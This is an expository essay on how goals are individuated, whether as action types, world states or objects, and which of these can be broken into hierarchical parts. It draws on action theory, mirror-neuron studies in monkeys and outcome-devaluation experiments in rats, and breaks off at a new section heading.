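# Goals as action types, world states or objects, and which of them can be broken down into parts

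## What a goal is, and three ways of stating one

In the philosophy of action, and in the psychology and neuroscience of movement, a goal is the outcome to which an action is directed. For example, someone gets up from a desk to fetch milk, or picks up a cup to clear a table. Fetching the milk involves smaller goals, such as getting to the kitchen and opening the fridge. Researchers on motor control commonly draw a tree, with the large goal at the top and ever smaller actions branching off below it. Whether such a tree makes sense depends partly on how the goal is worded. A speaker can name a goal as a more abstract action (drinking), a state of the world (a clean table) or a thing (the cup). These may not all divide into smaller goals in the same way, and some may not divide at all.

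### Goals and goal representations

Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, separate two uses of the word "goal". In their example, Lucina is waving her arms in the street. Her movements might attract your attention, hail a taxi or exercise her body. Her waving is directed to at least one of these outcomes, and that outcome is its goal in the everyday sense. But psychologists also use "goal" for a mental state, the one because of which her waving is directed to hailing the taxi and not to exercise. Sinigaglia and Butterfill keep the word for outcomes only. That is a good convention, and it is easier to follow if the mental state has its own name. A goal representation is a state of the agent that stands for a goal and helps to guide behaviour.

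Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, gives a more everyday example. He swings Isabel around, which makes her laugh and also breaks a vase. He could say that his goal was to make her laugh, not to break the vase. He would then be distinguishing between outcomes rather than describing his mental states. Breaking the vase was an actual outcome of his action but not a goal. If Isabel had burst into tears instead of laughing, his goal would still have been to make her laugh, so an outcome can be a goal even if it never occurs.

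Sinigaglia and Butterfill mention several accounts of what makes one outcome of an action its goal and another a side effect. On one account, the action stands in the right relation to an intention that specifies the outcome. On another, at least for some actions, a motor representation takes the place of the intention. Motor representations are the kind the brain uses to plan and control movement. On a third, the action has the function of bringing the outcome about, which requires no representation. So even when an action has a goal, it takes a further argument to show that the action involves a representation of that goal.

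People still confuse the two, partly because causes come before their effects, while a desired outcome lies in the future. Anyone who wants the goal to explain the action will therefore look for something already present in the agent and be tempted to call that the goal. In *On Having a Goal*, Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) make the point from the perspective of behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour by the history of its consequences and distrust inner causes. They ask what a goal could represent if it is a representation of a future event, since the future has no features yet.

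Much of this puzzle goes away once outcome and representation have separate names. An order form for a cake specifies a cake that nobody has baked. The form exists now and can set a baker to work; the cake is what must turn up for the order to count as filled. A goal representation would do its job in the same way, by fixing a satisfaction condition, which is what must be the case for the goal to have been achieved. (How a state of the brain comes to specify anything is a harder matter, and order forms are no help with it.)

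Observers also contribute to the confusion. Hommel (2021) points out in *GOALIATH* that describing a hand as trying to grasp a cup is much shorter than describing its path through the air. He recalls an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers watched geometric shapes move on a screen and made up stories about the shapes' goals. Hommel thinks scientists do the same when they watch people and rats, and that the only goal representation they can be sure of is the one in their own heads. He does not deny that agents have goal representations, but he thinks experiments, not just observation, were needed to show that people code the expected outcomes of their actions.

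### One cup, three kinds of goal

*Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) illustrates three ways of stating a goal with the example of grasping a cup. The goal can be a more abstract action, such as drinking, which people can do from a cup, through a straw or straight from the tap. It can be a desired state of the world, such as a clean table. Or it can be an object, in this case the cup itself. The same four researchers first drew the distinction in 2011, when they surveyed work on motor resonance (activity in an observer's motor system while someone else acts) and found all three senses in use.

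In ordinary talk the choice of form hardly matters, because each converts easily into the others. Drinking ends in the state of having drunk, and wanting the cup is presumably wanting it in one's hand. The forms differ in individuation, the rule for deciding when we have one goal, when we have two, and when we have the same goal again.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all reach for the same cup on a table. Ann wants to drink from it, while Ben and Carla want to clear the table, Ben by putting the cup back in the cupboard and Carla by throwing it away. If goals are objects, all three people have the same goal. If goals are world states, there are two, because Ann wants to have drunk and the others want a clear table. If goals are types of action, there are three, because drinking, putting away and throwing away are different actions. This last count depends on how abstractly one describes the actions.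 Putting away and throwing away could both be described as clearing the table, which would reduce the count to two, and the state of the table doesn't determine which description to use.

Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, used brain scans to study a case like that of Ann and Ben. Their 23 volunteers watched film clips of a hand grasping a cup. In some clips the table was set for tea, which suggested that the hand was picking up the cup to drink; in others tea was over, which suggested cleaning up. Both kinds of clip showed the same two grips equally often. An area in the right inferior frontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to both performing and watching hand actions, responded more strongly to the drinking clips than to the cleaning clips (p < 0.003). When the volunteers saw the two table scenes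 without a hand, the researchers found no reliable difference in the area's response (p > 0.19). They concluded that the area helps code why someone acts as well as what the person is doing.

The cup was the same in both cases, so the result is evidence against an area that responds only to the object of the grasp. It can't show whether the area responds to actions or world states, because drinking and cleaning up are different actions that also leave the world in different states. The paper's wording doesn't settle the question either, because it switches between the mental state and the outcome. Iacoboni and colleagues use "intention" for the why of an action, but they also call a woman's wish to grasp an apple her immediate "intention," or goal, and they describe ascribing an intention as inferring a new goal.

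### What psychologists have meant by the word

The standard definitions of a goal don't settle on a single form. Hommel quotes Austin and Vancouver, whose wide-ranging review defines goals as "internal representations of desired states". This definition places the goal inside the agent and seems to make it a representation of a world state. But Austin and Vancouver use "states" broadly, to include "outcomes, events, or processes". Drinking is a process, so on this reading a type of action is a desired state too, and the definition doesn't distinguish wanting to drink from wanting a clean table.

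Elliot and Fryer, whom Ramnerö and Törneke quote, define a goal as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Their "object" seems to mean whatever the agent has in mind, in any of the three forms. They go on to speak of something that is possible in the future, which fits an event or a state much better than a physical thing. If a cup is already on the table, for example, the future event would be someone holding it or drinking from it.

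Laboratory work also mixes these ways of stating a goal. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* (2023), a study of mirror neurons in macaques (cells that fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another individual act), defines a goal as an intended state of the environment. It then lists intermediate goals that include releasing a start button, touching an object and holding the object in its target position. These are actions, though with some effort one could rewrite each as a state of the hand and the object.

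Infant researchers tend to describe goals as objects. In a much-repeated experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, babies watch a hand reach for one of two toys. Uithol and Paulus (2014) note in *What do infants understand of others' action?* that "goal" here refers only to the toy, while the place the hand moves to is called a "location", although both are targets of the reach. Butterfill prefers to call the toy the target of the action and only one ingredient of the goal, since a person can have different goals involving the same toy, such as grasping it or pushing it away.

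Behaviour analysts have a version closer to the action form. Ramnerö and Törneke report Baum's view that a goal is a quality of an activity and not its cause. On this view, walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are different behaviours, not one behaviour with two goals. Ramnerö and Törneke find this unsatisfactory because a person who wants to be in the city centre may have several ways of getting there, all ending in the same place. That objection has force only if we distinguish goals by where the walker ends up, and Baum distinguishes them by what the walker is doing.

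Mixing these ways of stating a goal does little harm in, say, a questionnaire about life goals, but it causes problems when someone asks what the parts of a goal are, because a cup has different kinds of parts from an action.

### Types, tokens and a glass of milk

Breaking a goal into parts also requires distinguishing types from tokens. A type is a repeatable kind, and a token is one instance of it at a particular time. If a man fetches milk on Monday and again on Tuesday, he has performed two tokens of one type, fetching milk.

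When someone gets up to fetch milk, there is not yet a token, or particular act of fetching, for them to aim at, and if the fridge is empty there never will be. They aim to fetch some milk, and any of many possible trips to the kitchen would do. A clean table is a general goal in the same way, since it leaves open where the chairs stand and who did the wiping. Objects can be different, because the cup someone reaches for may be one particular thing that already exists, though a thirsty person will often settle for any cup.

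How general the type should be is rarely explicit. She may have wanted that mug, any mug, or just something to drink from. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) observe that adults infer the right level of specificity from many contextual cues, and they ask how infants, who have so little experience of actions and goals, come to do the same.

Uithol and colleagues also use the milk example. Suppose I want a glass of milk from the fridge. To get it, I have to get up from my chair, walk to the kitchen, open the fridge door and grasp the box of milk. I get up by placing my hands on the armrests, bending forward, stretching my legs and pushing off, and I place my hands on the armrests by stretching my arms and grasping the rests. These steps form a tree with the milk at the top, and the tree gets wider and less abstract on the way down. At the bottom, Uithol and colleagues put motor acts, such as closing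 the hand. They avoid calling these "movements" because a mere movement need not serve a goal, while everything in the tree does.

Researchers call the top of the tree the goal level, the desire level or the intention level. A desire is a state of the agent, while fetching milk is something the agent does, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the tree is an action hierarchy (a division of the action into subactions) or a control hierarchy (the levels of the process in the agent that produces the action). Uithol and colleagues propose asking of any such drawing what makes one level higher than another and what the lines between the levels stand for.

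The questions matter because the same tree diagram can represent different relations. In a parts list for a bicycle, the line from wheel to spoke means that the spoke is part of the wheel. In an army's chain of command, the line from general to colonel means that the colonel takes orders from the general. The milk tree can be read either way. The line from "open the fridge" down to "grasp the handle" may mean that the grasping is part of the opening, which would make the tree a part-whole hierarchy. Or it may mean that one thing, perhaps a command in the brain for opening the fridge, causes or modulates a separate command for grasping the handle, which would make it a causal hierarchy.

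Uithol and colleagues argued in 2012 that only a goal stated as a type of action can be at the top of a part-whole hierarchy, because desired states and objects have no parts that are actions. They also argued that even this hierarchy describes the action without explaining how the agent brings it about.

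## Goals as types of action

On the view that goals are types of action, the goal of an action is always a further, more abstract action. If Ann says she is reaching for a cup "to drink", she is naming something else she is going to do. An action can be more abstract than another in two ways. The first is by being less specific, as drinking is less specific than drinking from a cup because it leaves open how Ann drinks. The second is by being something the other action makes possible, as grasping a cup makes drinking possible without being a kind of drinking. To count Ann's goals, we therefore need a rule for when two descriptions of what she does pick out one action and when they pick out two. Philosophers have offered two rival rules.

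### One action or several

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes Donald Davidson's example of a man who comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar he knew nothing about. Davidson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, counted one action, with "flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" as three descriptions of it. He wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Anscombe's own example, in *Intention* (1957), is a man who moves his arm up and down, and thereby works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. She counts one action with four descriptions, each of which includes more of the consequences than the one before. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect.

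Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would count three actions in the burglar case. He defines an act as a person's exemplifying, or being an instance of, a property at a time. Flipping a switch, turning on a light and alerting a burglar are different properties, so the man performed three acts, each generating the next. One of Goldman's arguments is that a single action ought to have the same effects whatever we call it. Flipping the switch caused the light to go on, but it sounds wrong to say that turning on the light caused the light to go on.

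Davidson can reply with a point he made in a different dispute, about whether reasons can be causes. We can describe an event in terms of its cause or its effect even though the two are separate. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate. In the same way, "turning on the light" may describe the man's movement in terms of its effect. If so, "turning on the light caused the light to go on" is true but almost uninformative, which would explain why it sounds odd.

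Goldman's rule also produces a great many acts, which he accepted. Flipping the switch, flipping it quietly and flipping it quietly with the left hand are three properties, so they count as three acts, though anyone watching would see one flip.

Davidson and Goldman count actions differently, but on both accounts the man has two goals, flipping the switch and turning on the light. For Davidson, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are all the same action. The man's goal can't simply be that action, because then he would have only one goal, and it would be his goal to alert the burglar. Davidson held that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions, so we have to count the descriptions under which it is intentional, and there are two. For Goldman, these are three separate acts, and two remain once we drop the one the man didn't intend.

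The accounts differ over how the goal relates to what the agent does to reach it. If Davidson is right, the man's flipping the switch and his turning on the light are the same act, provided the bulb works. If Goldman is right, they are two acts joined by the by-relation, which some writers treat as a kind of hierarchy.

Neither account gives a rule for when to stop counting goals. If the man wants to flip the switch quietly, he could have one goal or two. Bonini, Ferrari and Fogassi (2013) raise the same problem in *Neurophysiological bases underlying the organization of intentional actions*. When someone opens a box of candy, the intention could be to grasp the lid, to remove the lid or to eat a candy, and Bonini and colleagues find it unclear which of these levels a scientist should look at.

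There may be no general answer. Whether Ben and Carla had one goal or two depended on how abstractly we described their actions. Neither account determines which description to use, because Ben intends both to clear the table and to put the cup back in the cupboard.

### Things to do

Part of the trouble is that "action" can mean either a token or a type. Jennifer Hornsby, whose book *Actions* appeared in 1980, uses the word only for tokens, which are events, and describes the repeatable types as things people do.

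Hornsby points out that what we intend are things to do, which English expresses with infinitives such as "to drink", "to turn on the light" and "to fetch some milk". The same phrases follow "try", "promise" and "persuade her". Things to do are well suited to being goals, because when someone gets up for milk, there is not yet a particular act of fetching to aim at.

The infinitive also has no subject of its own, so Ann and Ben can both have the goal to drink. But Ann's goal is met only if Ann drinks. Ben's drinking does nothing for it. A goal stated as a thing to do therefore carries a built-in reference to the person who has it, which "the cup is empty" lacks. (Whether every intention to do something is at bottom an intention that something be so is a further dispute.)

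We can't tell from the grammar what goals are, however. People also want to be rich, to have a clean table and to know Greek, and none of these infinitives names an action. Hornsby's point shows that goals can take the form of things to do, and that this form fits much of ordinary talk. To show that some goals must take that form, we need to find goals that we can't restate as world states without losing something.

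### Strolling, dancing and winning fairly

Activities without an end state are the obvious candidates for goals that are types of action. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, distinguishes telic actions, which have an end at some distance from the action, from atelic ones. House-building is telic because it succeeds and ends when the house is built. Walking is atelic, since anyone who is walking has already walked.

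Some goals are easier to describe as actions than as states of the world. When a woman goes out for a stroll after dinner, "being in the park" doesn't describe her goal, since she doesn't mind where she goes and will end up back at her own front door. "Having strolled" doesn't either, since it is true after a dozen steps, when she isn't yet ready to go home. "Being out on a stroll" gets her goal right, but only by calling the activity a state. Dancing is similar. A couple who waltz may finish exactly where they began, and nobody thinks that makes the waltz pointless.

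A woman who just likes strolling has strolling itself as her goal. Some people stroll because they want to be relaxed or to have had some air. Their goals are world states, and a pill or an open window might serve them as well as a stroll. The woman may decide to stroll for an hour, which gives the stroll an end point, but she still has to spend the hour strolling.

Ferrero also mentions what he calls dialectical activities, such as some of the better friendships, whose point is always open to reconsideration and may never be settled. If friends can't yet say what their friendship is for, it is hard to see what final state they could be working towards. Describing the goal as an action works better here, mainly because a person can be a friend to somebody without a finished description of success.

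Other goals specify both an end state and how to reach it. A chess player who wants to win fairly hasn't achieved her goal if she wins by moving a rook while her opponent isn't looking, even if she could have reached the same final position honestly. Similarly, a marathon runner could get to the finish line sooner by taxi, but she wouldn't have run the race. Logically, we can include the history in the state, as in "I have won and did not cheat". But that state mentions the action, so it's no longer an alternative to stating the goal as something done in a certain way.

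In *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Csibra (2007) discusses an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff in which an adult switched on a light box by pushing it with his forehead. Infants who only wanted the light on could have used their hands. In later versions of the experiment, infants who imitated the adult hardly ever copied his movement exactly. They touched the box with a cheek, nose or chin, and some kissed it or bit it. Csibra still counts this as imitation because they matched "pushing the box by the head" and did the rest in their own way. If that is a fair description of what they were trying to do, their goal was more specific than "the light is on" but less specific than the adult's exact movement.

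### Verbs that name a result

To open a window is to make it open, and to clean a table is to make it clean. Georg Henrik von Wright called the state named by such a verb the "result" of the act, and distinguished it from the act's consequences. Nobody has opened a window unless it ends up open, but someone can still have opened it if the room doesn't get cooler, because the cooling is only a consequence.

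Very different movements can count as the same type of action, which is awkward for the view that goals are types of action. People open doors by turning a handle, leaning on the wood or pressing a button for the motor. These movements have almost nothing in common, but they all count as opening the door because each ends with the door open. So the type "opening the door", which is supposed to determine when two goals are the same, seems to be defined by a state of the door. A critic can therefore argue that the goal is that state rather than the type of action.

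The criticism applies only to some verbs. The linguists Malka Rappaport Hovav and Beth Levin distinguish result verbs, such as "clean", "open" and "break", from manner verbs, such as "wipe", "scrub" and "run". Ben can wipe a table for ten minutes and leave it dirty, but he can't clean it and leave it dirty. "Stroll" and "dance" are manner verbs, so the criticism doesn't apply to the best examples of goals as actions. It does apply to fetching milk and clearing a table. It also applies to grasping, the neuroscientists' usual example, because a hand that closes on empty air hasn't grasped anything.

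Even with a result verb, the resulting state doesn't specify who brought it about. If the wind blows the window open just before Ann reaches it, the window is open but Ann hasn't opened it. Most people in her place would happily sit down again, which suggests that they wanted the window open and didn't particularly want to open it themselves. Small children, however, often want to perform the action themselves. A toddler who wanted to press the lift button is not consoled to find it already lit, because her goal was to press it.

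Csibra says in a note that, in theory, goals and subgoals are better treated as states of affairs, with "apple in the mouth" kept separate from the action that gets it there. For simplicity, his hierarchy for eating an apple still labels the steps as actions, such as grasping the apple and bringing it to the mouth. Many other diagrams in this field probably use action labels for the same reason, so the labels are weak evidence of what their authors think a goal is.

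### Grasping with pliers

The best-known relevant brain recordings come from area F5 of the monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to organise hand and mouth movements. According to *Grasping actions and social interaction*, a typical F5 hand neuron fires when the monkey moves its fingers to take possession of an object, but not when it makes similar finger movements to scratch itself. F5 neurons also fire when the monkey takes hold of something with the other hand or with its mouth. Researchers speak of a "vocabulary of motor acts", with separate entries for grasping, tearing and so on.

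Umiltà and colleagues (2008) tested whether the neurons follow some shared feature of the movements, such as the closing of the fingers, rather than the goal. They trained monkeys to pick up objects with two kinds of pliers. With ordinary pliers, closing the hand closes the tips on the object. With reverse pliers, the monkey has to open its fingers to close the tips. Motor neurons that were active when the monkey grasped with its hand were also active when it used either tool. Umiltà and colleagues conclude that the motor areas have a "goal-centered" organisation.

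The result is strong evidence that these neurons don't merely control the closing of the fingers, since the fingers moved in opposite ways in the two cases. It doesn't rule out that the neurons encode some other movement, because the tips of the pliers close in both cases, and a neuron might follow the closing of whatever touches the object.

Even if the neurons do follow the goal, the experiment doesn't show which form of goal they follow. It separates goals from finger movements, but the type of action (grasping), the resulting world state (holding the object) and the kind of object the monkey was after were the same with both tools. As with opening doors, the type of action depends on the result. Using the reverse pliers counts as grasping because it ends with the object held.

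A study of mirror neurons in the same area gives the action form a little more support. According to *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping*, virtually all the neurons that responded when the monkey watched a hand grasp something also responded to grasping with pliers, and many responded to spearing with a stick. But the response to the hand was the strongest and came earliest. If the neurons responded only to whether someone has got hold of the object, the method should make no difference, so they seem to be sensitive to manner as well as outcome. The delay, though, may occur because a monkey needs longer to work out what a person with a stick is doing.

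### Grasping to eat and grasping to place

Fogassi (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, reports an experiment in which he and five colleagues kept the grasp the same and changed what came after it. In two monkeys, they recorded from 165 neurons that were active during grasping. The neurons were in the inferior parietal lobule, an area further back in the brain that connects directly to the premotor cortex. In one condition the monkey picked up a piece of food and ate it. In the other it picked up an object, put it in a container and then received a reward.

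During the grasp, 106 of the 165 neurons (64.2 percent) fired more strongly or more weakly depending on what the monkey was going to do next. Of these, 77 fired more when it was going to eat and 29 when it was going to place the object. The other 59 showed no difference.

The two conditions differed in more than the goal, and the team checked the likeliest confounds one at a time:

- **Object.** The monkeys learned to place the same kind of food that they ate in the other condition, in return for a food they liked better. All 28 neurons tested kept their preference.
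- **Speed.** The wrist moved faster on the way to eating (a peak of 68.4 cm/s) than on the way to placing (62.8 cm/s). With the container moved up beside the monkey's mouth, placing became the faster movement, at 74.8 cm/s. All 18 neurons tested kept their preference.
- **Force.** A device held the objects with two different strengths, so that the monkey had to pull harder in some trials. This changed nothing in the 12 neurons tested.

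In later work that Bonini and colleagues review, changing the value of the food reward didn't alter the preferences either.

The first control is the most relevant to what form the goal takes. The monkey grasped identical food in both conditions, but the neurons still responded differently, so a goal that is just an object can't explain the difference.

Like the brain scans by Iacoboni and colleagues, the experiment does much less to separate actions from states, since eating and placing also leave the food in different places. Moving the container helps slightly, because the neurons showed the same placing response whether the food ended up beside the mouth or further away, and on a fine-grained count these are different states. But "the food is in the container" describes both outcomes. Separating actions from states would require a monkey to perform different actions that end in the same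 state. For example, it might pick up a rattle to shake it in some trials and to slide it along a rail and back in others, always returning it to the same spot. If the neurons still responded differently during the grasp, the rattle's final position could not explain the difference.

Some of the later recordings do suggest that manner and outcome go together in the brain. Bonini and colleagues describe neurons in both the parietal and the premotor area that fire more for one type of grip and whose firing also varies with whether the monkey will eat or place. In the parietal area especially, the activity reflects the grip first and the eating or placing afterwards. An action type can include both a way of holding the food and a purpose for holding it, while "food in the mouth" has no room for the grip. That is mild support for the action form. A defender of states can reply that the neurons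 combine a goal, which is a state, with information about how to reach it. (Whether such neural codes have parts of their own is a different question.)

### Csibra's reading of mirroring

Forty-one of the parietal neurons were mirror neurons, active both when the monkey grasped and when it watched an experimenter grasp. Fogassi and colleagues tested them while the experimenter either ate the food or placed it. Thirty-one of the 41 (75.6 percent) fired differently for the two actions during the grasp, before the experimenter had begun to eat or place the food. Of these, 23 fired more for eating and 8 more for placing. Of 19 neurons the team compared closely, 16 had the same preference whether the monkey was acting or watching. The team concluded that such neurons let a monkey read another individual's intention.

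Csibra doubts that observers understand an action's goal by mirroring the action. He proposes that the observer first works out the goal by other means, and the motor system then generates the action that would achieve it, to predict what the actor will do next. In the popular account, which its supporters call direct matching, the observer's motor system first copies the movement it sees. The observer then learns the actor's goal from knowing what it would achieve itself by moving that way.

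Csibra sees a dilemma in the eating and placing experiment. Perhaps the experimenter's hand moved slightly differently in the two conditions, as the monkeys' own hands did. Csibra notes that the team didn't report measurements of the experimenter's movements. If the neurons responded to that difference, they were copying movements, and nothing shows that the monkey understood an intention. If the movements were the same, the monkey must have worked out the goal from the context, such as whether there was a container, rather than by copying the movement. *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* makes a related argument based on the food and the container, which are purely perceptual cues. It concludes that mirror neurons at most contribute to understanding goals, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

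Other findings fit Csibra's account better than direct matching. Monkeys' mirror neurons don't fire when someone mimes a grasp with no object there. They respond to a hand reaching behind a screen if the monkey knows food is there, but not if it knows there is none, although the visible movement is the same. Some neurons respond to the sight of one action and control a different one that might follow it. In one study, one such neuron fired when the monkey saw someone put an object on a table, and also when the monkey itself grasped an object or brought food to its mouth. This pattern might be expected of a mechanism that predicts the next step, but not of one that copies the observed action.

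Csibra's dilemma is about observing actions, so it does not affect the findings from the 106 neurons recorded during the monkeys' own actions. A monkey does not have to infer its own goal from the presence of a container. The argument does block the inference from mirror neurons to the claim that observers understand goals as actions by re-enacting them.

His own account of how observers work out goals favours states, and the reason comes out in a formula. He treats the problem as one of probability:

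p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) / p(action)

The left side is the probability that someone has a certain goal, given what we see them do. To calculate it we need p(action | goal), the probability that someone with that goal would act in this way. Csibra suggests estimating this from past experience of which actions go with which outcomes, from simulation in one's own motor system, and from efficiency. The last relies on the idea that agents tend to pursue their goals efficiently, so an action is more likely given a goal if it is an efficient way of reaching it.

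We can judge whether an action is efficient only if we can state its goal separately from the means. If the goal is to jump, jumping is always efficient. In an experiment by Csibra and colleagues, 12-month-old infants watched an animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, as though the jump surprised them. It should not have surprised them if they had taken jumping to be the goal. They seem to have expected the circle to end up beside the other one by the shortest route. This expectation fits a goal stated as a world state, but it fits "getting to the other circle" equally well, and "getting to" is another verb that names a result.

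## Goals as states of the world

If Ben's goal is a clear table, many states of the world would satisfy it, because it makes no difference whether the kitchen is warm or what is on the radio. We can call the set of all states in which the table is clear G. Ben's goal is then G itself, and it is satisfied when the actual state of the world, s, is in G (s ∈ G).

This gives a strict rule for telling goals apart: two goals are the same if exactly the same states satisfy them. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" pick out the same states, so they are one goal. The rule also works well for goals that differ in how specific they are. The states that satisfy Ben, with the cup in the cupboard, don't overlap with those that satisfy Carla, with the cup in the bin, and both sets lie inside the larger set of states in which the table is clear. We can count the goals only once we have found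 out which set each person wants.

The rule counts too few goals when the goals are impossible. Squaring a circle with ruler and compass is impossible, and so is finding the largest prime number. No state satisfies either goal, so both are the empty set, and the rule treats them as one goal even though a person can pursue one without pursuing the other. Theories that treat the content of a belief as a set of possible situations have the same problem. It rarely matters for everyday goals involving objects such as tables and cups.

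### The agent's own part

In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) ask how a robot or an infant that starts with no goals could acquire them. They define a goal as an "equivalence set of world states" that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. Their equivalence set is what we have called G.

The clause about the agent's own action excludes mere wishes. Someone may want a sunny day, but Rolf and Asada don't count this as a goal because nothing she does could bring it about. They also exclude open-ended improvement, such as getting more reward, because there is no point at which the agent has achieved it.

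The table example needs a similar clause. Suppose Ben goes to fetch a cloth, and Carla clears the table while he is away. The actual state is now in G. Ben has what he wanted, but he didn't achieve it, just as Ann didn't open the window when the wind blew it open.

The clause has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, it only restricts goals to sets of states the agent could bring about by acting. The satisfaction condition is still s ∈ G, so Carla's tidying satisfies Ben's goal. On the strong reading, Ben's goal includes his own action, so it isn't satisfied if Carla clears the table. The toddler who finds the lift button already lit has a goal of the strong kind, but most people who clear tables probably don't.

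Both readings bring action back into the definition. The weak reading needs it only to distinguish goals from wishes, while the strong reading makes it part of the satisfaction condition, so the goal is no longer just a state of the table. Rolf and Asada seem closer to the weak reading, since they compare the goal with "the effect of the action, not the action itself". In one of their examples, the goal is to have a sandwich and the action is to say "make me a sandwich", so somebody else makes it. If making such a request counts as the agent's own action, Ben could also achieve his goal by asking Carla to clear the table.

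### One state, many routes

The main attraction of world states is that they leave the route open. Rolf and Asada start from a formula that is common in work on motor control:

reward = −‖x\* − f(a)‖² + e(a)

Here x\* is the outcome the agent wants, a is an action, and f(a) is the outcome that this action produces. The part between the bars is the distance between the two outcomes, so the reward falls as the agent misses by more. The last term, e(a), is a bonus or penalty that depends only on the action, such as a penalty for effort. When a robot reaches for something, a might be a list of joint angles and f(a) the resulting position of the hand. The arm has more joint angles than it needs to fix the position of the hand, so many different actions put the hand in the right place. The goal treats them all alike, and e(a) decides between them. (For someone who strolls just because she likes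 strolling, nearly all the value would be in e(a).)

Someone who wants a clear table can clear it, pay somebody to clear it, or leave the room in the hope that someone else will. These are very different actions, whereas a goal that is an action type allows variation only within that type.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card held in between, whereas Romeo climbs a wall built between him and Juliet. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo use the same contrast in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (2014) to separate goal-directed behaviour from reflexes and habits. In their view, goal-directed behaviour prescribes the end state but not the procedure for reaching it.

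Leaving the route open can also allow routes that Ben doesn't want. He could clear the table by tipping everything onto the floor. If he objects to that, G was too large, and he should have added the conditions that the cups are unbroken and the floor is clean. A set can be defined by any number of such conditions, but people seldom list them, so we can't work out the set from the words "a clear table".

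### What a rat presses a lever for

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment testing whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. Adams and Dickinson then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food, so that each rat came to dislike one of the two. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

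Withholding food during the test was important because otherwise a rat could have pressed the lever, tasted food it now found disgusting and stopped, without knowing beforehand that pressing would bring that food. Instead, the rat had to combine what it had learned before the illness, that pressing brings this food, with what it learned afterwards, that this food is horrible. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered pressing, the rats would have kept pressing. Researchers call the procedure outcome devaluation.

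Many later experiments lower the value of a food by letting animals eat their fill of it. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats could press two levers to earn different foods. After filling up on one food, they pressed its lever less than the other during five minutes in which neither lever produced anything (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). The result was similar across drug treatments.

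*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used two flavours of Ensure, a nutritional drink. The mice earned one flavour by pressing, and before each test they were given 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or the other. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other. They drank about the same amount before both tests, so the difference wasn't simply due to fullness.

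Animals can also fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a particular lever when they received a particular signal. Some of them then received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and learned to avoid the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When pressing no longer produced pellets, they pressed as much as rats that had received harmless salt solution. They pressed less once the pellets returned, so they did dislike them, but the dislike had no detectable effect on their pressing before then. Before the test, an observer would have had no reason to doubt that these rats were pressing for food.

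Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, use results like these to decide when an animal's action should be explained by intentions. They require the action to depend on both a belief that it causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. Devaluation tests for the desire because it changes the food's value to the animal without changing what the lever does.

To test for the belief, experimenters change what the action does. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. Because the bird kept pecking, food stopped following the signal, and the pecking eventually died out. Food then followed the signal again, so the bird went back to pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.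 If the bird had wanted food and believed that pecking prevented it, it would have had no reason to start pecking again when not pecking was bringing it food.

Heyes and Dickinson admit that the criteria can miss genuine desires. A researcher might switch rats from hunger to thirst, expecting them to value sugar solution differently, and find that they press for it as before. This would not show that the rats have no desire for the solution. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that the switch does change how rats press, but only if the rats have already had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

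Heyes and Dickinson write an animal's belief as cause(R, access(O)), meaning that response R causes access to outcome O. In these rat experiments, O is a food and access to it is a state of affairs, so the notation allows either to be the rat's goal.

The flavour results rule out merely being fed as the goal state. If the mice had only wanted to be fed, drinking either flavour beforehand should have reduced their pressing equally. Whatever form the goal takes, it has to include the flavour. Devaluation is a good way to find out which features belong in G.

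These experiments are a poor way to find out whether the goal is a state at all, because the food, having the food and eating the food all go together in them. Feeding the animal beforehand may give slight evidence against the food itself being the goal. Drinking for 45 minutes changes the mouse but not the drink, so it is drinking or having more of the drink that has lost value. But someone who thinks goals are objects can say that the drink was the goal until the mouse had had enough.

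The thirst result doesn't settle the question either. Thirst changed how the rats pressed only after they had tasted the sugar solution while thirsty, which suggests that they learn the value of particular foods and drinks. If their goal had been relief from thirst, a state of their own bodies, we might expect thirst alone to change their pressing. But they may have wanted relief all along without knowing that sugar solution provides it.

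Some evidence also suggests that it can matter to a rat whether it produces the state itself. Glen Jensen reported in 1963 that rats with a dish of free food in the cage still pressed a lever for part of their meals. The pressing was wasted effort if all they wanted was to have food. They may have liked pressing, or been checking that the lever still worked.

### Intending to and intending that

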